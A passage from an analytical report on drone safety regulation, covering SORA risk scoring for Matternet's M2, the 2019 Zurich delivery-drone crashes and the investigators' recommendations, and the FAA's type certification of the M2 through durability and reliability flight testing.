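| Medium (1 point) | 5 | IV | IV |
| None | 6 | V | V |

Without credit for the parachute, the SAIL is one level higher in air risk class c and two levels higher in class b. In both classes the result is SAIL V, which requires a type certificate for the drone and high robustness for 15 of the 17 objectives. At SAIL III, only the objective on operating procedures requires high robustness. Nine others require medium robustness and six require low, and the applicant does not have to address the last one.

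A rough calculation shows why the credits have this effect. At 15,000 people per square kilometre, about one person stands in the 65 square metres that a crash endangers. If every crash killed one person, the operator could crash only once in a million hours and still meet the target. Sheltering cuts the expected deaths to a tenth, and the parachute cuts them to a hundredth of that, or one death per 1,000 crashes. The operator could then lose control once in 1,000 hours and still meet the target. That is ten times as often as at SAIL IV, as one would expect of SAIL III.

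The parachute also lets the wind carry the drone farther. A drone sinking from 120 metres at 5 metres per second takes 24 seconds to land. In a wind of 8 metres per second, the strongest steady wind the M2 could fly in, it would drift about 190 metres. The simple rule gives a buffer of only 120 metres, so the operator has to draw a wider one and count the people in it.

The containment requirement is easier to meet. The M2 covers 3.6 kilometres in three minutes, so the ring around the flight area takes the minimum width of 5 kilometres. At SAIL III or IV, the lowest level of containment is enough if the average population density in the ring is below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre of the flight area.

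FOCA has since given Matternet a certificate for SAIL III flights of the M2 out of sight over populated areas, as Unmanned Airspace's *Matternet receives light UAS operator certificate for advanced drone operations in Switzerland* reports. SAIL III appears in only one column of the table, so FOCA must have accepted a ground score of 4 and an air class of a or b.

### Spain's first SAIL III authorisation

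On 1 July 2026 the Spanish operator CATUAV, which trades as BCN Drone Center, announced Spain's first SAIL III authorisation. It covers deliveries beyond line of sight in urban areas with one aircraft, RigiTech's Eiger 3. Spain's aviation safety agency, AESA, assessed the application under SORA 2.5 and new EASA guidance on how to meet the SAIL III requirements. The work took nearly a year, according to the company's announcement in sUAS News, *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain’s First SAIL III Authorization* (2026).

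One of the first uses should be medical deliveries in southern Catalonia, which the company is still developing with local health organisations. It has reported no deliveries yet.

The announcement does not include the scores, but the table narrows them down. AESA must have accepted a final ground risk of 4 over a town, and an air class below c, where urban flights normally start. For a drone of up to 3 metres over a city centre, the operator would have to lower the ground risk by three points and successfully argue for a lower air class. The flights may avoid the centre, in which case the ground risk would start lower and need less reduction. RigiTech's part in the work shows how much a SAIL III operator depends on the designer, who holds most of the evidence about the aircraft.

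### Coarse scores

SORA's band below 50,000 starts at 5,000, so one route can have ten times as many people living under it as another with the same score. On SORA's assumptions, a crash of the M2 at the top of the band would endanger more than three people, and the score would still be 7.

If the M2 were only 30 centimetres narrower, it would fall in the 1-metre column and start at 6. With the same credits it would finish at 3, which in air class b means SAIL II.

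Some real improvements also leave the SAIL unchanged. In air class c, every ground score of 5 or below gives SAIL IV, so an operator flying over a city would not lower its SAIL by replacing a medium parachute with a better one, though it could have other reasons to do so.

EASA defends the assumptions as conservative. The method rates the whole route by its busiest square, even if the drone crosses that square in ten seconds, and treats nearly every hit as fatal. An operator who finds the columns too crude can calculate the area its own drone would endanger. EASA also warns against using SORA as a checklist, and the authority can raise the air risk class when local traffic makes the standard one too low.

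I find this answer only partly convincing.

Conservative assumptions protect people on average but do not help an authority tell a good operation from a mediocre one with the same score.

### Who writes the assessment

The applicant chooses the map, draws the buffers, claims the credits and proposes the SAIL. It has an interest in proposing a low SAIL, since each higher level requires more evidence and costs more. Many applicants pay consultants to prepare the papers.

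Regulators have built several checks into the process. EASA advises applicants to settle the ground score, air class and SAIL with the authority before collecting evidence, to catch errors early. FOCA publishes an official population map, which counts jobs as well as residents, and treats the results of its online calculators as indicative only. FOCA deals with the operator, never with the consultant, and expects the operator to understand and justify every part of the application.

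These checks take staff time, and FOCA says a very high number of applications has made its processing times longer than usual. The checks are lighter at the lower levels. At SAIL III, the authority accepts the applicant's declaration for the six objectives with low robustness unless it asks for more. Matternet's certificate reduces the authority's role further by letting the company itself authorise new operations in Switzerland and Berlin.

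Companies also helped write the method. The contributors that JARUS lists for version 2.5 include employees of Matternet, Zipline, Wing, Amazon and RigiTech, alongside officials from about 30 countries. Murzilli, who led the group for FOCA, is listed under his own firm, Murzilli Consulting. Unmanned Airspace's *FOCA authorises Swisscom Broadcast for BVLOS SAIL III test flights at night* reports that the firm has since helped Swisscom Broadcast get FOCA's permission for those flights. Few people know this field well, and a method written without the companies would probably have suited their aircraft badly. Still, some of the same people have written the rules, applied them and advised on how to satisfy them.

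### Does the parachute deserve its credit?

Giving a parachute two points in the risk assessment means claiming that it prevents 99 of every 100 deaths. That is true only if the parachute opens, stays attached and slows the drone enough. FOCA had itself tested the M2's parachute before its line snapped in May 2019, so a regulator's test doesn't guarantee that a parachute will work.

The current rules are stricter. For any credit, no single probable failure may both bring the drone down and disable the parachute. For two points, the parachute must also open automatically, and EASA must verify the design regardless of the SAIL. For one point, the designer's own tests and analysis can be enough. In the Zurich example, though, one point leads to SAIL IV, where EASA examines the design anyway.

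Flight experience is a weak substitute for such checks. Even if all of the 3,000 flights up to April 2019 had lasted eight minutes, like the longest trips across Lake Zurich, they would total 400 hours, which is too few to show that an operator loses control less than once in 1,000 hours. One of those flights also came down in the lake.

The STSB calculated that, even with a working parachute, a loaded M2 sinking at 5 metres per second hits the ground with 165 joules, about twice the 80 joules that many authorities have used as the threshold for fatal injury. In 2023 it recommended that FOCA make sure such a landing poses no risk of serious injury to people below.

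FOCA agreed only in part. It replied that the 80-joule figure came from research on bullets and other projectiles and describes the energy a body absorbs, which can be much less than the energy of the falling drone. European law uses the figure for drones that don't need individual permission to fly, which excludes the M2. For drones that do need it, FOCA relies on an injury scale from car-crash research. It added that SORA treats every direct hit as fatal until the applicant proves otherwise.

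The reply addresses the number well but is weaker on the recommendation, which was about serious injury, whereas SORA counts only deaths. EASA's guidance equates a 30% chance of serious injury with a 10% chance of death, so a parachute could earn one point even if the drone descending under it would seriously injure about three in ten of the people it landed on. FOCA considered the matter closed, and the STSB accepted this in November 2023, according to FOCA's *SR 587* (2025).

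## Zurich 2019: two crashes and what the investigators found

FOCA let the M2 fly over Zurich on the understanding that a parachute would lower it to the ground if something went wrong. In 2019 the flight termination system activated on two delivery routes within fifteen weeks. The parachute held in January but came off in May.

### The lake, 25 January

The January drone took off from the Klinik im Park at 10:09 with blood samples for the laboratory across the lake. It climbed to 60 metres and accelerated to 19 metres per second. At 10:10:05, a few seconds after crossing the shore, it lost its satellite signal. Five seconds later the flight termination system stopped the motors and released the parachute. The flight director's screen showed the alert "FTS fuse false", which meant that the parachute had been released. By then none of the four commands could have any effect. The drone hit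 the water at about 4 metres per second and sank in 20 metres of water. The flight director called the police, as the emergency plan required.

The STSB traced the loss to a connector that Matternet had modified. It carried a 5-volt supply shared by the satellite receiver, which the drone needed throughout the flight, and an optical sensor, which it needed only for landing. The connector's pins sat very close together, and a short circuit between them very probably cut the power to both devices. The investigators ruled out icing on the propellers but could not rule out leftover moisture inside the housing.

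Matternet replaced the connector and gave every drone two satellite receivers with separate power. In test flights, Matternet cut power to one receiver, and the drone could keep flying with the other. FOCA classed these as major changes and inspected the drones. When Swiss Post (2019) announced that flights would resume on 15 April, it said the drone's safety mechanisms had "worked flawlessly".

The STSB, however, criticised the parachute system in its report of 11 April because the release depended on a small separate battery and its control unit. If either failed, the drone would fall from 60 or 120 metres and hit the ground with about 6.5 or 13 kilojoules of energy. Those figures fit an empty drone; a loaded one would hit with nearly a fifth more. Essential systems in crewed aircraft either have several backups or keep working after a partial failure, but the M2's only automatic emergency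 procedure had neither safeguard.

The investigators also noted that, apart from its plan for a lost phone link, the drone's only response to a serious deviation was the parachute. The hardware would have allowed the flight director to release the parachute manually, but Matternet had not provided for that. The January drone was still flying stably when its motors stopped, so a powered landing might have been possible.

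Despite this criticism, the STSB made no recommendation in April, four weeks before the second drone crashed. The board thought a recommendation would serve little purpose while JARUS was revising its guidelines and Europe was adopting new drone rules.

### The wood, 9 May

On the morning of 9 May another M2 carried blood samples from the University Hospital to the university's Irchel campus without trouble. It took off empty for the return flight at 10:37:35 and began to shake about 47 seconds later.

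All three of the drone's motion sensors recorded rapidly growing vibration. The drone pitched back and forth, at times beyond its 20-degree limit, and its speed swung between 13 and 17 metres per second. At 10:38:46, about 100 metres above a wooded hillside, the flight termination system stopped the motors and ejected the parachute. The line between the parachute and the drone broke, so the drone hit the forest floor without braking. The parachute drifted into the trees 330 metres away.

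A forest playgroup was meeting nearby. Two kindergarten teachers saw the drone crash about 50 metres from them, and neither they nor the children heard any warning. The siren was still sounding faintly when people reached the wreck. Nobody was injured.

The shaking lasted more than 20 seconds, compared with five seconds in the January failure. But the flight director's data did not include vibration, so nothing on the screen showed a need to act. Once the motors had stopped, the flight director could not control the drone.

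### Three sensors and two calculations

The M2's flight controller, a commercial Pixhawk Cube Black, contained three inertial measurement units, sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. ArduCopter, an open-source program that Matternet had modified, used a Kalman filter to estimate the drone's position and attitude from their readings. The filter predicts the next state from the last one, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement.

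The program ran two of these calculations at once, each with its own motion sensor. One steered the drone and the other was a backup. This protects against a sensor that stops working, but less well against one that gives wrong readings, because when two results disagree, the program can't determine which is wrong. With three, it can discard the one that differs from the other two. Matternet's software was derived from a May 2017 test version of ArduCopter that could run only two calculations, so the company had to decide in advance which of the three sensors to leave out.

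A single number in the configuration made that choice. The sensors count as 1, 2 and 4, and the setting is the sum of those in use:

| Setting | Sensors in use | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | The program's default, and Matternet's choice after the crash |
| 5 | 1 and 3 | The drone that crashed in May |
| 7 | 1, 2 and 3 | The controller maker's advice from 2 May 2019 |

Matternet chose 5 because sensors 1 and 3 had agreed closely during test flights in the United States in late January, while sensor 2 differed. The STSB considered the choice understandable. On 9 May, however, sensors 1 and 2 agreed closely and sensor 3 diverged, so the program was comparing sensor 3 with one of the two that agreed. The default setting might have prevented the parachute from deploying that morning, though it would not have fixed the vibration.

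When the difference between the two calculations passed a fixed limit, the program started its error routine. ArduCopter lets the user choose what that routine does. Matternet had connected it to the flight termination system, so a mismatch between sensors stopped all four motors.

The STSB never established why the drone shook. It considered a malfunction of sensor 3 unlikely and thought a resonance more likely, perhaps set off by a bird strike or earlier damage to a propeller. Searchers never found one of the propeller blades. The investigators ruled out overload because the wind was light and the motors were drawing about 25% less current than at their earlier peaks.

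Matternet later said that two of the sensors sit on mounts that absorb vibration and the third does not, which would explain the disagreement. But the STSB could not match the sensor numbers in the flight logs to the physical units.

### The parachute line and the siren

The parachute's line ran around one of the aluminium booms that carried the motors. When the parachute opened, the sudden load bent the boom, and the Zurich Forensic Science Institute found a sharp edge at the bend. About four centimetres of the line were missing, which matches the boom's circumference. The line was strong enough for a straight pull, but the edge cut into it and it snapped.

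There had been a sign of this in January. When the parachute jerked the falling drone, its line broke a piece out of the plastic housing beside the attachment. The STSB correctly took the damage as a sign that the parachute had worked, and the repairs that followed dealt with the power supply.

In its letter in STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 553* (2019), FOCA describes the attachment as a "single failure", a point where one broken part defeats the whole system, and admits that both Matternet and FOCA overlooked it in the design review.

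FOCA conceded less about the siren. It replied in STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 554* (2019) that the signal was meant only to warn people under a drone descending by parachute, not one in free fall. The investigators did not find this fully convincing, because whether people hear a siren depends mainly on how loud it is. The teachers were 50 metres away. A working parachute would have given them more time to react, but only if they could hear the siren.

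### How hard a working parachute lands

The line's failure drew attention to a separate problem, the hard landing under a working parachute. The STSB's figure for a loaded M2 is half its mass of 13.2 kilograms times the square of 5 metres per second, the highest sinking speed that Matternet gave:

½ × 13.2 × 5² = 165 joules

Matternet's maximum was 156 joules, about twice the customary 80-joule limit. The STSB traces that limit to First World War-era military research on gunshot wounds.

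Removing the cargo would not bring the impact energy below 80 joules. An object's sinking speed under a given parachute rises with the square root of its mass, so an empty M2 of 11.2 kilograms would come down at about 4.6 metres per second and hit with roughly 118 joules. To stay under 80 joules at full weight, the drone would have to sink at no more than 3.5 metres per second, which would require a parachute with about twice the area.

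The investigators also compared the M2 with a 2021 American rule on flights over people, which sets limits of about 15 and 34 joules. On that basis they called the drone a significant danger to people on the ground, with or without cargo. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the M2 because the American limits apply to the energy a person absorbs, the same objection FOCA raised to the 80-joule figure.

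The parachute still greatly reduces the impact energy. Without it, an empty M2 falling 100 metres would hit the ground with about 11,000 joules, ignoring air resistance, which is more than 90 times its energy under the parachute.

### Four rotors or six

If one of the M2's four rotors fails, the drone can't stay under control and the parachute has to open. A drone with six rotors can still land after losing two, as long as they are not next to each other. To quantify the difference, the STSB assumed that a motor with its propeller fails once in 1,600 hours, a rate it called typical but had not measured on the M2.

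- Four rotors, any one of which is enough to bring the drone down: 4 ÷ 1,600, or one failure in 400 hours.
- Six rotors, two of which must fail: (6 ÷ 1,600) × (5 ÷ 1,600), or one in 85,333 hours.

The first sum is right, but the second counts every pair of rotors twice, once for each order of failure. Six rotors make 15 pairs, not 30, so the answer should be one in about 171,000 hours. If only neighbouring pairs are fatal, as the STSB suggests, just six pairs matter and the figure improves to one in about 427,000 hours.

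Both corrections favour six rotors. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that rotors fail independently. A flock of birds, a bad batch of motors or water in the electronics can disable two at once. If one failure in a hundred also disabled a second rotor, a six-rotor drone would lose two about once in 27,000 hours. It would then be about 67 times safer than a four-rotor drone in this respect, compared with more than 400 times in the corrected calculation.

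FOCA rejected the STSB's call for redundant propulsion. In its letter in the STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 591* (2023), it objected that the idea ignores common-cause failures, added complexity and the risks of more maintenance. It also argued that prescribing a design contradicts SORA's risk-based approach.

The objection weakens the STSB's calculation, but six rotors are still much safer than four even after a generous allowance for common causes. FOCA's letter also doesn't address the figure for four rotors. One rotor failure every 400 hours would by itself exceed today's SAIL III limit of one loss of control per 1,000 hours. To meet that limit, a four-rotor drone needs motors that average at least 4,000 hours between failures. The M2's motors may last that long, but neither the STSB nor FOCA gives a measured figure.

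Extra rotors would not necessarily have saved the May drone in any case. Its motors were still running when the software stopped them.

### Seven recommendations

The STSB made two recommendations to FOCA in an interim report in June 2019 and five more in its final report, which it approved on 6 June 2023, four years after the crash.

| No. | What FOCA should bring about | FOCA's reply | STSB's rating |
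|---|---|---|---|
| 553 | The parachute withstands the load on it | Agreed | Implemented |
| 554 | People on the ground can hear the warning | Agreed in part | Partly implemented |
| 587 | A drone landing by parachute poses no risk of serious injury | Agreed in part | Implemented |
| 588 | Operators follow service bulletins on flight-critical parts and software | Agreed in part | Implemented |
| 589 | Matternet changes the parachute's triggers so that the drone first tries to end the flight in a controlled way | Agreed in principle | Implemented |
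| 590 | Drones do not take off in conditions that could cause condensation or icing | Agreed in part | Implemented |
| 591 | Matternet aims for redundant propulsion | Rejected | Not implemented |

"Implemented" means very different things in the two cases. For the parachute line, Matternet changed the hardware on every drone. For ending a flight in a controlled way, FOCA's letter in STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 589* (2023) mentions no change to the triggers. FOCA argues that SORA already requires operators to define and test procedures for technical faults. Those are mostly procedures for people, and in both crashes the software ended the flight before anyone could follow one.

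FOCA's reply on weather has a similar gap, as it does not discuss the January accident, which had raised the suspicion of moisture. In STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 590* (2023), FOCA noted that the weather had played no part in the May accident and that the M2 had passed stricter water tests than the rules required.

Responsibility for reviewing drone designs also changed during the four-year wait. FOCA's engineers had reviewed the M2's design in 2019, and FOCA had approved the drone. On 1 January 2023, the European drone regulations took effect in Switzerland. Under them, the European agency EASA checks designs and national authorities check operations. FOCA cited this division in its replies to three of the five later recommendations, all three of which concerned the drone's design.

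### The conditions for flying again

Swiss Post stopped all drone flights after the May crash. FOCA then ordered four changes to the M2 and its operation:

- Matternet had to fit a guard against abrasion and a second parachute line.
- A design review had to show that the parachute system met F3322, the industry standard for drone parachutes.
- The maintenance documents had to provide for repeated inspections of the parachute system.
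- The drone's top speed over the ground fell from 20 to 16 metres per second.

Matternet went further by removing the sharp edges, wrapping the contact points in stainless steel and replacing the intermittent beep with a continuous 100-decibel siren. The drone would no longer start unless both calculations were working, and software would search every flight log for errors. The company also hired a head of safety and set up a safety management system.

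Matternet was more cautious with the motion sensors. It went back to comparing sensors 1 and 2 and kept the third as a backup in case both failed. Its list of changes, which it calls non-exhaustive, does not mention a third calculation, although the STSB had found that the drone could not isolate a wrong signal because it lacked one. Two damped sensors should disagree less often, but if they did disagree, the program would still have no third result to identify the wrong one.

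Swiss Post, the customer, added its own safety margins. It lowered the limit for steady wind from 8 to 6 metres per second and for gusts from 12 to 10, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Technical improvements required to resume Swiss Post drone healthcare deliveries*. It also appointed a board of aviation experts, whose advice is summarised in *Experts issue a good report for Swiss Post and Matternet* (2020), a notice from IPC, an association of postal companies. The board's recommendations included having an independent body monitor safety processes by the end of March 2020. They also included giving Swiss Post, which until then had limited control over Matternet's drone operations, the right to obtain information from the company.

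Flights resumed in Lugano on 27 January 2020 after an eight-month grounding, as Carey reported in *Swiss Post Resumes Delivering Lab Samples By Drone*. Zurich took longer, partly because the coronavirus interrupted the service. According to IPC's *Swiss Post and Matternet to resume drone operations following interruption* (2020), test flights on the route of the May crash were to start on 31 August, and Swiss Post and Matternet had moved the flight path over the forest further east in consultation with FOCA.

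FOCA gave the STSB a further list of conditions under which Zurich flights had resumed. The operator needed a risk assessment under version 2.0 of SORA, and a competent third party had to confirm that the parachute qualified for the highest level of robustness. The evidence was the F3322 standard, flight tests and a review by the American regulator, the FAA. The list also included the louder siren and the wet-weather tests.

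It is unclear when each of these conditions applied. The list describes operations current in 2023. FOCA told the STSB that it had already used version 2.0 to approve Matternet in 2019, but FOCA's letter in STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 587* (2023) gives 18 March 2022 as the date from which it based authorisations on that version. The independent check of the parachute may therefore have come after the first flights resumed.

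### What the approval had missed

FOCA took care in approving the M2. It hired two outside firms to judge the air risk and the ground risk. It had planned a one-year permit for the lake route but issued one only until the end of April 2019, because warm weather would bring bathers to the shore below. These precautions concerned where and when the drone flew, but faults in the drones themselves caused both crashes.

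The parachute attachment was the clearest omission, since F3322 already covered it. The standard also calls for a manual parachute release and labels that warn rescuers about the device, and the M2 had neither. Manual release would not have helped in either accident, because the software released the parachute automatically both times. It would matter if the software failed to detect that the drone was in trouble.

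A parachute reduces the harm of a crash, but a parachute system that stops the motors on a bad reading can also cause one. In January the system brought down a stable drone because of a small electrical fault, and in May it shut off motors that were still running. After the January accident, Matternet repaired the satellite receiver's power supply and FOCA inspected the repair. The STSB's account gives no sign that either of them then looked for other single faults that could trigger the same shutdown.

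The flying record was already poor, with two losses of control in roughly 400 hours, or one per 200 hours. A drone that met the SAIL III limit would still have about a 6% chance of two or more losses in that time, so the crashes might have been bad luck. Under the SAIL IV limit of one per 10,000 hours, the chance would be below 0.1%.

The approval also included no reliable way to learn of problems in parts that Matternet bought from others. In April 2019 the maker of the flight controller published a service bulletin in an online forum about faulty motion sensors in some recent units, and kept editing the text. On 27 April the maker, under the username proficnc, posted *Cube flights restored under the following conditions*. It allowed owners to fly again if they installed the latest software and assessed the consequences of a failure, but not over people. On 2 May the maker added advice to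 use all three sensors. A week later the M2 crashed near the playgroup.

The bulletin did not formally apply to that drone, because it covered controllers bought from January 2019 and Matternet had bought this drone's controller in the last quarter of 2018. Since the STSB doubted that sensor 3 had malfunctioned, the defect described in the bulletin probably did not trigger the crash. But the maker's remedy, comparing three sensors instead of two, addressed the weakness that let a vibration cause an emergency. The maker later extended the advice to all its controllers.

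Even a company that read the forum every day could not have applied the whole remedy in time, because the STSB dates it to ArduCopter 3.6.12, which seems not to have existed yet. In December 2019 the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2019) still treated 3.6.11 as the newest release in that series when it warned of another ArduCopter fault. However, the software available in late April 2019 could already switch away from a faulty sensor, and Matternet was using a base two years older.

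The STSB objected to the forum itself. Makers of crewed aircraft usually publish numbered and dated bulletins in one list, so that operators can see what has changed. The board advised makers of drone parts to do the same and to tell affected operators promptly. Other organisations were already closer to that practice. In May 2019 the drone maker Freefly issued its customers a numbered and dated notice, *SB01 Alta Pro flight controller sensor defect* (2019), about a suspected sensor defect in a flight controller it used. In New Zealand the regulator warned the public and recommended that operators ground the affected aircraft until a fix was proven.

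FOCA accepted part of the criticism. In its *SR 588* (2025), it undertakes to press operators harder to follow bulletins on flight-critical parts and software, and to check that they do when it reviews their manuals or audits them. It still regards EASA as the authority responsible for design and continuing airworthiness. The approach depends on operators hearing about the bulletins, and FOCA relies on the makers of the parts for that, though it has no direct authority over them.

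## United States: the type certificate for the Matternet M2

FOCA had assessed the M2's design only when authorising particular flights. In the United States, Matternet applied to the FAA for approval of the design itself on 21 May 2018, eight months before an M2 crashed into Lake Zurich. On 7 September 2022, Matternet announced that the M2 was the first non-military drone to receive a US type certificate.

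According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020), Matternet wanted approval for a battery-powered drone weighing up to 29 pounds (13.2 kilograms) to carry medical materials. It would fly beyond visual line of sight and over people, no higher than 400 feet and no faster than 45 miles an hour. One pilot could be responsible for up to 20 drones at once. The weight and top speed match those of the drone that flew over Zurich.

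### Testing the aircraft instead of its parts

For a crewed aircraft, the maker shows part by part that the design meets the published standards. Many of these standards assume a pilot on board, and some require cockpit instruments.

Section 21.17(b) of the certification rules provides another way to certify "special classes" of aircraft that have no standards of their own. The FAA may write criteria for a single design if they provide a level of safety equivalent to the existing standards. In February 2020 the agency made clear that it would certify drones this way. An aviation lawyer quoted by the trade magazine Vertical thought this would encourage innovation because companies would not have to fit their aircraft to general standards.

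The FAA chose durability and reliability testing. It reasoned that because small drones differ so much from crewed aircraft in size and complexity, flying the complete drone and setting some design requirements would achieve the same safety objective as checking each component.

The approach also suited companies that buy many of their parts from others. ASSURE, an FAA-funded university research group, followed several applicants through the process. Its *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022) reports that makers had trouble finding ready-made parts of known reliability. When the FAA later asked for detailed drawings of every third-party part, several makers did not have them or had no right to use them.

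Only drones that the FAA classed as "low risk" could use this method. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) lists the conditions. The drone must stay below 400 feet, away from open-air crowds and out of known icing, with no more than 20 aircraft per pilot. Its kinetic energy may not exceed 25,000 foot-pounds, or about 33,900 joules. An M2 at full speed has about 2,600 joules, which is far below the limit but more than 30 times the 80 joules that the Swiss investigators took as the threshold for a fatal injury.

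The FAA kept design requirements where it thought flight tests might not be enough. The maker must track every software change, record defects, and protect the drone against hacking. It must also list the parts whose failure could bring the drone down and set mandatory maintenance or a life limit for each. If the command link fails, the drone must automatically carry out a safe action described in the flight manual.

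### The flight tests

The failure-free flights are the main test. They must cover the full range of conditions for which the maker wants approval, including distance, weight, balance, temperature, air density, speed and wind, and the worst combinations. Once a drone has begun the test, every flight it makes goes into the report. Mechanics may do only the maintenance that the manual allows, and the drones must go through the same rough handling and shipping as in service.

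ASTM's practice quotes the FAA's method and suggests a minimum programme for each part of it. The maker needs at least three drones. If it wants one pilot to oversee 20 drones, it must fly 20 complete missions at the same time with one pilot in charge.

Four outcomes count as failures: loss of flight, loss of control, loss of containment (leaving the permitted area) and an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. The FAA later defined "loss of flight" to include an unplanned parachute landing outside the recovery zone. Both Zurich crashes would have counted as failures in such a test.

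The tests must not require exceptional piloting skill or alertness. The FAA took this idea from crewed aviation, where designers have to allow for pilots of ordinary skill and alertness. Two commenters asked what average skill means for drone pilots, since they can qualify without a practical exam. The FAA replied that the applicant should use pilots of average skill with a conventional pilot's certificate, not experts with thousands of hours.

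In another set of tests, the crew causes failures on purpose. ASTM's minimum programme includes these:

- **Motor:** the crew remotely disables at least one motor at a critical moment, with the drone at maximum weight and its worst permitted balance.
- **Command link:** the crew cuts the link during take-off, during landing and as the drone enters and leaves forward flight.
- **Satellite navigation:** the crew disables it in the same phases and near the boundary of the flight area.
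- **Control station:** the crew switches off the whole station during an automated flight.
- **Several drones:** at least three drones fail at the same time, and at least one of them needs action from the pilot.

These tests are easier to pass because the drone may come down as long as it stays under control and within its area. A drone that cannot fly with a dead motor can pass by opening its parachute and descending safely. The M2's four rotors, which the Swiss investigators regarded as a weakness, therefore did not prevent certification.

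ASTM's programme requires each of these demonstrations only once, which is very little evidence about a parachute. The M2's parachute held in its first emergency over Zurich and tore off in its second, so it could easily have passed a single trial. The FAA's method partly makes up for this by going back to a component standard and referring applicants to F3322 for parachutes, according to ASSURE.

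The proposed criteria also required the pilot to be able to end a flight, change the route in the air, abort a take-off or landing and regain a lost link. The design had to guard against ending a flight by accident. The Zurich flight director could not have changed a drone's route in the air. The maker had to demonstrate detect-and-avoid only if it asked for approval of that function.

The last tests concern strength. The maker has to establish a life limit for the airframe by testing it under repeated loads. The maker also has to fly the drone at 5% above its maximum weight without losing control, which for the M2 means flying at about 30.5 pounds.

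### The rule of three

A run of flights without a failure puts an upper limit on how high the failure rate could plausibly be, though it does not show that the rate is zero. A short calculation gives the limit.

Suppose a drone fails on average λ times per flight hour. The chance that it flies N hours without any failure is

e^(−λN)

If λ is high, a long clean run is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of N hours would happen only 5% of the time:

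e^(−λN) = 0.05

λN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/N

The last column below shows how long a test would take with three drones, each flying eight hours a day.

| Failure-free hours (N) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time with three drones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 hours | 4 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 hours | 13 days |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 hours | 6 weeks |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 4 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 3.4 years |
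| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 342 years |

By this measure, a company would need 3,000 flight hours without a failure to show the reliability that SORA expects at SAIL III, and 30,000 hours for SAIL IV. Testing alone is practical for SAIL III but hardly for SAIL IV.

To have a good chance of passing, the drone must be much more reliable than the level being tested. A drone that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has only a 5% chance of flying 3,000 hours without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need to average about one failure in 28,500 hours.

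The rule assumes, among other things, that the failure rate is constant, although worn parts fail more often than new ones. Testing three drones for 1,000 hours each provides little evidence about what happens to a drone in its 2,000th hour. To account for this, the FAA bases the life limits of essential parts on the failure-free hours of the test aircraft that has flown the most.

The test must also resemble real service. The FAA asks for the worst combinations of conditions because hours flown in calm weather are little evidence of how the drone handles gusts. The design must stay the same throughout, because hours flown with an old connector are weak evidence about a new one.

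Finally, the rule holds only if the maker fixes the number of hours beforehand and runs the test once. A drone that fails on average once every 100 hours has a 5% chance of completing 300 hours without a failure. If its maker could restart the test without improving the drone, the chance of at least one failure-free run in ten attempts would be 40%.

### How many hours the M2 flew

The FAA's criteria set no number of test hours. The number belonged in the means of compliance, a document that the agency gave to applicants but did not publish. ASSURE was still urging the FAA to publish it in December 2022. The hours depended at first on population density and later on a "reliability category", and ASSURE found that this and other changes made it hard for applicants to budget and plan tests. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for a Wing drone states that the method depends on the reliability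 level the applicant has proposed to meet.

Matternet (2022) mentions only "thousands of flights", but this is enough for a rough estimate. *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* (O'Connor) gives the M2's range as 20 kilometres, which takes about 17 minutes to fly at top speed. Even 10,000 flights of that length would total only about 2,800 hours. If none failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 920 hours, close to the SAIL III limit. The actual bound was probably weaker because many test flights must have been shorter, although slow flights and hovering would have added time.

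### From the proposed criteria to the final ones

Matternet had permission to start the durability and reliability tests before the public saw the criteria. Aviation Week's *Matternet Announces Progress Toward Drone Type Certificate* reports that the company announced the permission on 12 May. The year was probably 2020, because Matternet's own release mentions its first deliveries during the coronavirus pandemic. The FAA proposed criteria for the M2 on 20 November 2020, in a batch covering ten drones.

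The M2's final criteria followed on 25 February 2022, according to the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*. The agency had meanwhile changed its approach to low-risk drones in general. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2 describes the changes in almost the same words as its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5, which was also meant to deliver medical supplies.

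The proposed criteria based the drone's required reliability on the most densely populated area it would cross, and limited it to areas no more densely populated than its tests justified. The final criteria instead tie the testing to the limits of the operating environment that the applicant describes in its concept of operations, which can include airspace, congestion and geographic boundaries as well as population density.

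However, the FAA still used the old basis in 2023, when it proposed criteria for Wing's Hummingbird that limited flights to areas no more densely populated than those in the concept of operations.

The proposal had covered the whole system, including the control station. In a larger change, the FAA decided in a memorandum of 13 July 2021 to apply its rules on design approval, production and maintenance only to the aircraft. It uses the term "associated elements" for everything else the drone needs to fly safely, such as the control station and communication links.

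The drone must send the pilot the information needed for safe flight, and the applicant must specify the ground equipment that receives it. The FAA approves either that particular equipment or a minimum specification, and writes it into the certificate as an operating limit. The durability tests must use equipment that only just meets the specification. The FAA reviews the complete system later, when an operator applies for permission to fly.

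The split allows a company to replace a control-room computer without reopening the design approval, provided the new one meets the specification. But it also leaves part of the safety assessment for later, because certifying the aircraft cannot establish whether one person can watch 20 drones effectively. That depends heavily on the screens, the alerts and the crew's training. In the Zurich crash of May 2019, for example, the flight director's screen showed nothing about the vibration that was shaking the drone.

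The boundary between the aircraft and its associated elements is not entirely clear either. In 2022 the FAA counted communication links as associated elements, but in 2024 it told commenters that the command link is part of the aircraft for cybersecurity. ASSURE also warned that the FAA's approach to ground equipment did not fit international airworthiness standards, which could discourage makers that hope to export their drones.

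The FAA made smaller changes too. It added definitions, renamed "critical parts" as "flight essential parts" and required a more detailed concept of operations.

### Objections and replies

The European regulator EASA wanted makers to follow a structured development process for critical software. Two individuals asked the FAA to require DO-178C, the software standard for crewed aircraft. The FAA refused both requests. It would accept DO-178C as one option, but it did not intend to review how a company writes its software. It considered passing the tests enough to give confidence in the components of a low-risk aircraft.

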